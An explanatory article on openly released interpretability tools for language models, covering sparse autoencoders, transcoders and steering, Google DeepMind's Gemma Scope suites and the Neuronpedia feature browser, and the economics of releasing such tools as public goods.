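# Openly released interpretability tools as a shared good among AI developers

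## What interpretability tools do and what makes them a public good

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model as it turns input text into output text. Most of the models studied are large language models. They learn their abilities from data, and the people who train them usually cannot tell how they arrive at a given answer. Finding out requires special tools, some of which are expensive to make. Since 2023, AI developers, universities and small non-profit groups have given away many of these tools, along with websites for browsing the tools' results and remote access to models too large for most research groups to run.

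Some openly released interpretability tools come from frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models and usually keep those models' parameters private. Many of the users are outside researchers who have no access to the internals of those closed models and work instead on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. It seems odd for a company to pay for a tool and then give it to everyone, including competitors. Economists commonly argue that such goods end up in short supply. How well that argument applies here depends on what the tools are.

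### Activations and the need for weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation, in which each number belongs to one neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations of a layer with d neurons as points in a d-dimensional activation space.

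A neural network is easier to study than a brain in some ways. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. But they can do this only if they, or someone acting for them, have the weights. Activations are computed from the input and the weights, and a company that sells access to a closed model returns text and keeps the intermediate numbers. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose provider supplies internal states, and concluded that research on internal mechanisms is impossible on such models. Open weights are enough for many questions about these mechanisms, but studying how training shaped the model may also require the training data. *From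 Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares auditing a model through queries alone to crash-testing a car, and auditing it with the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

### Neurons and features

Reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

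Their usual explanation is superposition. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, so instead of giving a concept its own neuron, training assigns it a direction in activation space, which is a fixed proportion of activity across many neurons. A direction that tends to correspond to one concept is called a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that feature directions need not line up with the neurons' axes, because the architecture fixes the axes and training determines the directions.

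When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, different combinations of features can become indistinguishable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They represent red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and other colours as weighted sums of the arrows. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) then lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). Limiting each colour to two of the three arrows removes the ambiguity, but salmon can then no longer be represented. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested small networks at different levels of sparsity, for example with five features in two dimensions, and found that they stored extra features when those features were sparse.

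It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many laboratories, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is valid or merely useful. Superposition also doesn't account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They explain this with the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together and that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so the neuron ends up responding to two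 features.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, somebody has to find the directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on a model's activations. From an activation h it computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and then a reconstruction of h,

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z is a list of n numbers, one per feature. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that n is often at least 32 times the number of neurons. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc measures how strongly one feature is present. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions. The two b terms are constant offsets, and f removes negative values.

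Training aims to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most entries of z at zero. Bricken and colleagues did this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. Suppose an activation lies exactly 5 units along one feature's direction. If the SAE gives that feature the value a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, where λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the minimum lies at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE finds the right feature but gives it a strength of 4.5 instead of 5.

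Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, work done at OpenAI, avoided this with the TopK rule, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). The rule keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training then needs only the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active features outright. (Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suites use another rule, JumpReLU, with learned thresholds.)

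A case with two neurons and three features can be worked by hand. The feature directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The example uses the same directions to encode and decode, with no offsets and k = 1.

| Activation | Values for A, B, C | Kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | C = 5 | (3, 4) |
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | A = 3 | (3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2.6 | A = 3 | (3, 0) |

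The SAE rebuilds (3, 4) exactly from the third feature and (3, 0) exactly from the first, so three features fit in two dimensions. The first neuron has the value 3 in both cases, so its value alone would not distinguish them. TopK is also needed because C overlaps with A. The activation (3, 0) produces a value of 1.8 for C, and keeping that value too would give the reconstruction (4.08, 1.44). In the last row, the reconstruction is wrong because the SAE is allowed only one feature and loses the 1.

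The top row has a less visible problem, because the activation (3, 4) is also 3 units of A plus 4 units of B. If the model had produced it that way, the SAE would still return C, with no reconstruction error to reveal the mistake. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, and nobody would learn anything from it. In practice, SAE reconstructions are far from perfect. The largest SAE in that work had 16 million features and used activations from GPT-4. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

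### Transcoders, steering and automated interpretation

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the next step of the computation uses it. Much of that computation happens in the MLP, a block in each layer that processes every token's activation separately. A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that this makes the direct effect of a feature on a feature in a later layer the product of two numbers. One is the earlier feature's strength on the present text, and the other is a constant that comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every text. A similar calculation gives the effect of each token in the vocabulary on a feature. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, the top tokens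 included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested Polish surnames before the researchers had looked at any sentences. Transcoder features seem about as readable as those of SAEs. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Anthropic's circuit tracer builds on a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, and joins its features into attribution graphs.

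Steering means changing a model's output by adding, strengthening or suppressing a feature while the model runs. The researcher alters the feature values from z to z′ and adds only the difference to the activation:

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z).

In the example above, doubling A in the activation (3, 1) gives (6, 1). Swapping in the edited reconstruction would give (6, 0), mixing the intended change with the SAE's error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend controls of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They caution that if steering changes the output as predicted, this shows that the edit caused the change, but the unedited model may still reach its answers in a different way.

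Training yields features without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is strongest. They cannot read the passages for millions of features themselves, so they have a language model write the descriptions, a method called automated interpretation. It sometimes includes a score for how well a description predicts where the feature fires, but these scores can be misleadingly high. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" scored well although it is far too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis to test on new text that includes near misses.

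### What developers release, and who would pay for it

A public good is not used up when someone uses it, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. National defence is the standard example and the first one listed in *Public Goods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The modern theory starts with Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper (see Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*). In the pure case, serving another user adds no cost. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls that definition highly restrictive, and interpretability tools meet it only in part.

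Code comes closest to being a public good. Anyone can copy a training program without leaving less of it for others, and once copies are circulating, the developer cannot realistically recall them.

Trained artefacts, such as the finished weights of an SAE, are just as easy to copy. They have narrower uses, since an SAE fits one place in one model and is of little use to anyone who cannot obtain that model's activations. But they spare other people the training, which can take a lot of compute. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Training can also go wrong. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the features stopped firing altogether when they took no measures to prevent it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, avoided this work by using transcoders with 163,840 features each, which Hanna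 and Ameisen had already trained and released for the Qwen-3 models.

By contrast, a hosted service that runs a large open-weight model and returns its activations has a limited number of processors, so one user's job can delay another's. The operator can also refuse access. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes such a service, which lets many users share one running copy of a model. Sharing lowers the cost per user, but someone must keep paying for the machines as long as the service exists.

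Suppose a tool costs 10 to make and is worth 4 to each of five developers. Its total value to them is 20, so it is worth making. That total leaves out outside researchers, who might value the tool highly but have little to pay with. A developer that pays for the tool alone loses 6, while splitting the cost equally leaves each developer 2 better off. But if the other four would build it anyway, a developer gains 4 by paying nothing. If all five reason this way, nobody builds the tool. This is the free-rider problem, and *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one task of the subject is to explain how people come to provide public goods without coercion. Developers have released tools, so the example must misdescribe their situation in some way.

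A single developer might value the tool at more than 10 for its own work. It would then build the tool whatever the others do, and decide separately whether to release it. Release adds a much smaller burden: documentation, support, and any advantage rivals gain. That advantage could be trivial or decisive, and an outsider can rarely tell which.

Releasing a tool may also bring the developer a private return, which in the example would have to exceed 6. Such a return would not be unusual. University of Hawaii's *Public Goods*, a textbook chapter, supposes that perhaps a third or half of the social benefit of new inventions spills over to others, and the inventor still keeps a return. Interpretability tools might bring a return in at least three ways, all of them hypotheses until tested against evidence on developers' motives. Released tools may help with recruitment, because researchers who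 have learned on a company's tools know the company and need less training. Outside users may find faults that the developer would otherwise have to find at its own expense. The tools may also promote use of the developer's own open models, as tools for Gemma might do for Google and tools for Qwen for Alibaba.

The hypotheses imply different things about what a company would release. If it wants to attract recruits, a good paper with code might be enough. If it wants outside testing, it has to release the trained artefacts, since nobody can check an SAE without its weights. A company that wants to promote its own open models has little reason to train tools for anyone else's.

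## Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suites

Google DeepMind has trained two suites of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma models and released the weights for free. The first, Gemma Scope, came out in August 2024 for Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for Gemma 3 and added tools that span several layers.

### The 2024 suite and what it cost

Most SAE research on modern models had covered only a single layer, often in proprietary models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, argued that tracing a computation through a model requires SAEs at every layer, and that the cost of training them was holding back research outside industry.

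In each layer of a model like Gemma, an attention block moves information between tokens, and an MLP follows it. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs of two widths at each of these sites, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the smaller model and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the larger one, making 408 SAEs in total.

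The suite covers only three of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model. At a few layers, the dictionaries have up to about a million features. Each SAE comes in several versions that differ in how many features are active at once, which brings the total to more than 2,000 SAEs.

Training the Gemma Scope SAEs took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of storage. The storage figure reflects the size of the activations. Each residual stream activation in Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 four-byte numbers, and most of the SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, so the activations from one place in one layer take up roughly 100 tebibytes. The model has 126 such places. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations on disk because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same data. By their calculation, storing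 activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute than training the full suite. With 131,000 features, one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. A well-funded university group could perhaps manage that, although it would also need disks that deliver more than a gibibyte per second. Training over 2,000 SAEs would be much harder. A developer that has already stored the activations can train another SAE with far fewer resources than a newcomer needs to train its first, so it makes sense for one developer to do the work for everybody.

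### How JumpReLU works

The SAEs in both suites use JumpReLU, a rule that decides which features are active. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced it for SAEs and tested it on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU takes the place of f in the SAE's encoder equation. For each feature, it compares the raw value v, the feature's entry in W_enc h + b_enc, with a threshold θ that belongs to that feature alone:

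JumpReLU(v) = v if v > θ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold removes false alarms, such as the value of 1.8 that feature C received from the activation (3, 0) in the worked example. Suppose the same feature gets 3 or 5 when its concept is present. The older ReLU rule removes only negative values, so the 1.8 remains. Lowering the feature's offset by 2 removes it but also reduces 3 to 1 and 5 to 3. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that rescaling does not fix this. No single multiplier turns 1 and 3 back into 3 and 5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 changes the 1.8 to 0 and leaves 3 and 5 unchanged. Unlike TopK, it also allows the number of active features to vary from token to token.

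Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (number of active features).

The penalty counts active features and ignores their strength, so it does not push strengths down as the older penalty did. But counting makes the threshold hard to train. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.001 changes the loss only for the rare activation that gives some feature a raw value in between. For any other activation the loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent would never move the threshold.

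The average loss over many activations does change, because a few of them have raw values between 2 and 2.001 and the higher threshold switches the feature off for those. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the slope:

d(average loss)/dθ = (I − λ) · p(θ).

Here p(θ) is the density of the feature's raw values at the threshold, I is the average increase in squared error when a feature right at the threshold switches off, and λ is the penalty saved by switching it off. If I is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, switching off a feature at the threshold saves more penalty than it adds in error, on average, so the slope is negative and training raises the threshold. If I is 0.8 and λ is still 0.5, training lowers the threshold.

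The training program estimates this slope from each batch, using only raw values in a narrow window around θ. It computes the SAE's output with the true jump but substitutes an artificial derivative inside the window when computing gradients, a method called a straight-through estimator. The window was 0.001 wide, with activations scaled to an average squared length of 1. A narrower window includes too few values and makes the estimate noisy, while a wider one biases it.

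At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs on the layers tested, and better than Gated SAEs, an earlier design. Five people rated 405 features from the three kinds of SAE and found them about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which seems right. They also had Gemini Flash, one of Google's closed models, explain features and then predict their activity from the explanations. The predictions for an SAE with random weights scored much worse than those for the trained ones but still clearly above zero, so a positive score alone is weak evidence that a feature means anything.

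### What Gemma Scope 2 adds

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version tuned for chat. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretability tools for all ten models.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs at every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
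| Features per SAE at every layer | 16K and 65K (2B), 16K and 131K (9B) | 16K and 262K |
| Chat models | three layers of 9B | all sizes |
| Transcoders | one set, for 2B | every layer of every model |
| Multi-layer tools | none | crosscoders for all sizes, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Stored data | about 20 pebibytes | about 110 petabytes |
| Trained parameters | hundreds of billions | over 1 trillion |

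The last two figures for the new suite come from Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The company said that, to its knowledge, the suite was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The suite has about five times as much stored data as the first. The team had already deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, as it mentions in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

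Four layers of each model, at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of its depth, have a finer range of SAEs with up to a million features. For one combination of width and sparsity at these layers, McDougall and colleagues also released SAEs trained from different random starting weights. Outsiders can compare these SAEs to see which features appear every time and which depend on the starting weights.

Many of the transcoders are skip-transcoders. An ordinary transcoder has to predict the MLP's whole output from its features, although part of what an MLP does is roughly linear and needs no features to describe it. A skip-transcoder handles that part with an extra matrix:

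ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip h.

Here h is the MLP's input and ŷ the predicted output. The extra path lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because whatever passes through W_skip has no feature and therefore no label.

Each crosscoder covers the four selected layers together. It can represent a concept that persists across layers as a single feature, whereas separate SAEs would represent it as a separate feature in each layer. In Google's version, a feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones, so no feature can use information from a later layer to explain an earlier activation.

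Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic's circuit tracer uses, exist only for the two smallest models. Their features write to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, which probably explains the restriction. To save computing, McDougall and colleagues initialized the multi-layer tools from trained single-layer ones. They went through the layers from first to last, picking features and skipping any that closely resembled one already picked.

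For the chat models in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind continued training the base models' SAEs on the chat models' answers to prompts from two public conversation datasets. This takes less compute than training new SAEs, and it lets researchers compare the two versions of an SAE directly. Earlier evidence suggested it would work. Lieberum and colleagues had inserted base-model SAEs into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and its predictions suffered only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat version itself. The base-model SAEs compared less favourably on reconstruction error. The researchers speculated that chat tuning adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token. Those features might matter to someone studying refusals or deception, and the extra training in Gemma Scope 2 may or may not be enough to find them.

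### Matryoshka training

Google DeepMind also changed the training to reduce a fault called feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fault with SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a new feature for that name fired instead. Anyone using the general feature to detect female names would miss Lily, and could not tell this from the feature's strongest examples.

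The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "female" as (1, 0) and what is specific to Lily as (0, 1), so the activation for "Lily" is (1, 1). An SAE can use two features, one for each part, with a penalty of 2λ. It can also give the Lily feature the combined direction and leave the "female" feature off, which reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of λ. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward the second option.

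Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, arranges the features in nested dictionaries. The first dictionary might contain the first thousand features, the next one those and several thousand more, and so on up to the full set. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation alone, and the loss adds up all their errors:

L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖² + other terms,

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features.

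In the example, suppose the small dictionary contains only the "female" feature and the full dictionary contains both features. If the "female" feature is off, the small dictionary returns (0, 0), with a squared error of 2, and the full dictionary has no error, so the total loss is 2 + λ. If the "female" feature is on, the small dictionary returns (1, 0), with a squared error of 1, and the Lily feature supplies the rest in the full dictionary, so the total loss is 1 + 2λ. Keeping the "female" feature on gives a lower loss whenever λ is below 1.

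Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with a known hierarchy of features. The standard SAE's general features stopped firing when their special cases fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's general features kept firing. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active on average, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption and were better at removing a chosen concept, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. Wider dictionaries usually make absorption worse, so the method matters most for large SAEs like those in Gemma Scope 2.

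It is less clear how well Matryoshka training worked in the second suite. Google DeepMind claims in its announcement that the method resolves certain flaws of the first suite, but the technical paper lists as an open problem whether it helps with feature splitting, a related fault in which a general feature breaks up completely into narrow ones. As a check, the paper reports that features early in the order fire more often than later ones, as expected if they are more general. This is consistent with success but does not measure absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that retraining an SAE will recover the same useful features.

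### Measured quality

McDougall and colleagues used two measures to test reconstruction on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens. The first, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The second, delta loss, is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

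The unexplained fraction was roughly the same at all three places in a layer, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Gemma 2. They suggested that a single MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error there does limited harm, whereas every later layer depends on the residual stream itself. A user who sees only the unexplained fraction would therefore underestimate the damage from an SAE on the residual stream.

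For the 1B model that McDougall and colleagues plot, more active features and wider dictionaries improved reconstruction without much effect on interpretability. They measured interpretability by giving a language model an explanation of a feature and asking it which of several passages make the feature fire. Features that fire often scored slightly worse. The first suite contained some features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and Gemma Scope 2 added a penalty against them. In a test on 50,000 passages, an aggressive version of that penalty removed such features entirely. McDougall and colleagues also report that cross-layer transcoders gave smaller attribution graphs than single-layer ones, which agrees with Anthropic's results, but they show only one example, a prompt on the 1B chat model.

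Both papers state that researchers have no agreed measure of a good SAE. McDougall and colleagues list other unsolved problems: SAEs miss features that wider SAEs catch, they may merge independent concepts into one feature, and it is unclear whether they beat simpler methods on practical tasks. For the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues found that delta loss was smallest on formulaic mathematics and largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection, possibly because the training text was mostly English.

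### The licence and outside use

Google released both suites under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The models have separate terms, such as Gemma 2's custom licence. According to Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card, users can load an SAE in a few lines of code with the open-source library SAELens. The card recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity for most purposes. People without the necessary hardware can try a demonstration on Neuronpedia's website.

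Neither suite covers Gemini, Google's closed commercial models. The choice of Gemma fits the hypothesis that companies release tools partly to promote their own open models. The release also fits the hypothesis about outside testing, since both papers invite readers to look for faults in the SAEs. Both papers say the purpose is to help safety research, and the release alone cannot show which motive mattered most.

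Google DeepMind credits the first suite with enabling work on hallucination, on secret knowledge in models and on training safer models. Other researchers use the SAEs as a baseline. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) evaluates them at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B alongside newly trained SAEs, on 113 classification tasks in which a simple classifier may use only a few features. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in that comparison trained on about 50 million tokens, while the Gemma Scope SAEs had trained on at least 4 billion. Without the release, including a baseline of that size would have required training one.

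*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits the descriptions that language models write for features, testing them across languages, scripts and rewordings. It uses Gemma Scope 2 at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, with 16,384 features per SAE. The breakdown of effects in the 27B model also held in the 1B and 12B models, and the same general structure appeared in Llama 3.1 8B with a different group's SAEs. The test conditions separated cleanly from their baselines only when the researchers read the features at the last token; averaging over all tokens blurred the difference. The researchers chose public SAEs and labels because they wanted to audit what practitioners use. Training their own SAEs for every layer of three models would have been expensive, and the audit would have covered SAEs that nobody else relied on.

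A problem with Google's own metric came to light in the same way. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) note that some models produce a few enormous activation values, which make one direction account for most of the variance. An SAE can then score well by reconstructing that direction and little else. In an extreme case, SAEs they trained for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

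Delisle and Tan then applied the same test to released suites. For Gemma Scope, the error outside the dominant direction was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error, and SAEs from two other groups fell in the same range. For Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio was 2.1, so an SAE with 10% of its variance unexplained would typically leave about 21% unexplained outside that direction. Comparing the two suites by total error therefore favors Gemma Scope 2, though its SAEs are not necessarily worse than the older ones. Delisle and Tan needed the SAEs' weights for this test because the error in a single direction cannot be calculated from a published total.

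## Neuronpedia, the public browser of model features

Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look up what the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) respond to. Finding this out requires running a large amount of text through the model, and Neuronpedia publishes the results so that others don't have to repeat the work.

### From a game to a research tool

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. As Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the site used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team, and data from an earlier collection by interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

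OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron, but Lin thought many of them weren't very good. He built a role-playing game, with leaderboards and an item shop, in which players looked at text that made a neuron fire and explained what it responded to. He hoped to use their answers to train better explainer models. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. A language model did the scoring, so the result shows only that people could beat GPT-4 on that measure.

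The game served a single research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it and turned to helping researchers, guided by Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small. The site added pages for Bloom's roughly 295,000 features and an API that lets programs request the same data. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* compares the plan to the shared databases of genetics. Lin and Bloom were cautiously optimistic about SAEs, and they hoped the site would also help people find out quickly if the method didn't work.

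### What a feature page contains

Feature 20,156 in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B is easy to interpret. Neuronpedia shows two labels for it, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" from GPT-4o mini and "dashboard" from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The page shows the feature's top-activating texts, which are the passages in a sample where it reached its highest values. The sample here was 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature fires on 0.003% of those tokens, or roughly 100, and this share is called its density.

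A feature's strongest examples can mislead, because the feature may respond to something else when it fires more weakly. The site therefore lets users type in their own text and see where the feature fires. Sample length also matters, since a 128-token passage can't show that a feature depends on something 300 tokens earlier. Rare features are also hard to assess. For one feature of Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.000% over about 122 million tokens of chat data, which after rounding could mean that the feature never fired or that it fired 600 times.

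**Promoted and suppressed tokens.** In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Each token has an output vector u, and its logit is essentially the product of u and the final activation. The site estimates a feature's effect on a token by using the feature's direction d in place of the activation:

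effect on the token = u · d.

For the direction C = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, a token with output vector (1, 2) scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the feature promotes it, while one with output vector (−1, 0.25) scores −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, so the feature suppresses it. The page lists the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring tokens. For the dashboard feature, the highest are forms of the word itself, with scores up to 2.17.

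This calculation uses no text, so it gives some independent support for a label based on text. But it ignores all the layers between the feature and the output. The dashboard feature is in layer 9, with 32 layers after it. A feature that early may work mainly by activating other features, which the list would not show.

The list also always contains ten tokens, even if the feature has no real effect on any of them. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so some will have fairly high or low values by chance. The dashboard feature's suppressed tokens include "wine" and "EconPapers", and none has a value below −0.36, so they probably mean nothing. The Gemma 3 feature's label ends in "managed dashboard projects", but its top promoted tokens are "VIDED", "Resol" and "Resolved", with values of at most 0.41.

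The one-word label "dashboard" comes from the recipe in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*. A language model receives 24 tokens around each of the feature's activation peaks, along with the tokens the feature promotes most, and writes a short explanation with little further instruction.

Different labelling models can give the same feature labels with different meanings. For one feature of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has a label from GPT-3.5 Turbo about discussions of funding for projects and one from GPT-4o mini about the word "funded". Only the first label implies that the feature should activate on "The project received a grant". Some labels aren't explanations at all, such as one on Neuronpedia that begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS", apparently a scrap of the labelling model's own notes. A single short label also poorly describes a neuron or feature with several unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope*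 (2026) addresses this by using several language-model agents to work on an explanation in stages.

The quality of a label also depends on the instructions given to the labelling model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The usual instructions produced labels like "snippets of code", which applied to all of the model's training data. Instructions written for Python produced "for loop and its iterable". Negative values are also meaningful in this model. One neuron was most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted", so a page showing only the positive examples would have left out half of what it does.

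**The score.** Some labels have a score of up to 100. In the original method, which the site took from OpenAI, a second language model sees the label but not the feature's values, and guesses the value at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values, times 100. Suppose the GPT-2 feature fires only on the word "funded":

| | The | trial | was | funded | by | a | grant |
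|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess from "the word 'funded'" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess from "discussion of funding" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The narrow label scores 100 and the broad one about 65. But both could score 100 on the sentence "The trial was privately funded". An overly broad label loses points only if the test text contains something it wrongly covers, and the method relies on texts where the feature fires strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, introduces five other ways to score explanations. Neuronpedia's labelling server now uses EleutherAI's software.

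Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that many labels have no score because scoring costs even more than labelling. They also admit that people choose many settings by intuition, such as the wording of the instructions and the data the labelling model sees.

**Steering.** A user can pick a feature and a strength, and the server adds that multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes. Results at large strengths can be misleading. For example, adding 10 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (3, 4) gives (9, 12), which is three times as long as the original. Later layers may never have received anything like it in training, so strange output may not reflect what the feature normally does. Neuronpedia found small models easy to oversteer with a related tool. Output also varies because models usually pick each token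 partly at random. Users can make steered and unsteered answers easier to compare by fixing the random seed and lowering the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness.

### Opening the code and data

On 31 March 2025, Lin released Neuronpedia's code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The release included over 4 terabytes of data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. The team had paused most major changes for two months to prepare it. Until then, every collaboration had depended on the site's few engineers. After the release, researchers could write the code for new projects themselves, and Neuronpedia could add it to the public site. People could also run private copies with their own models.

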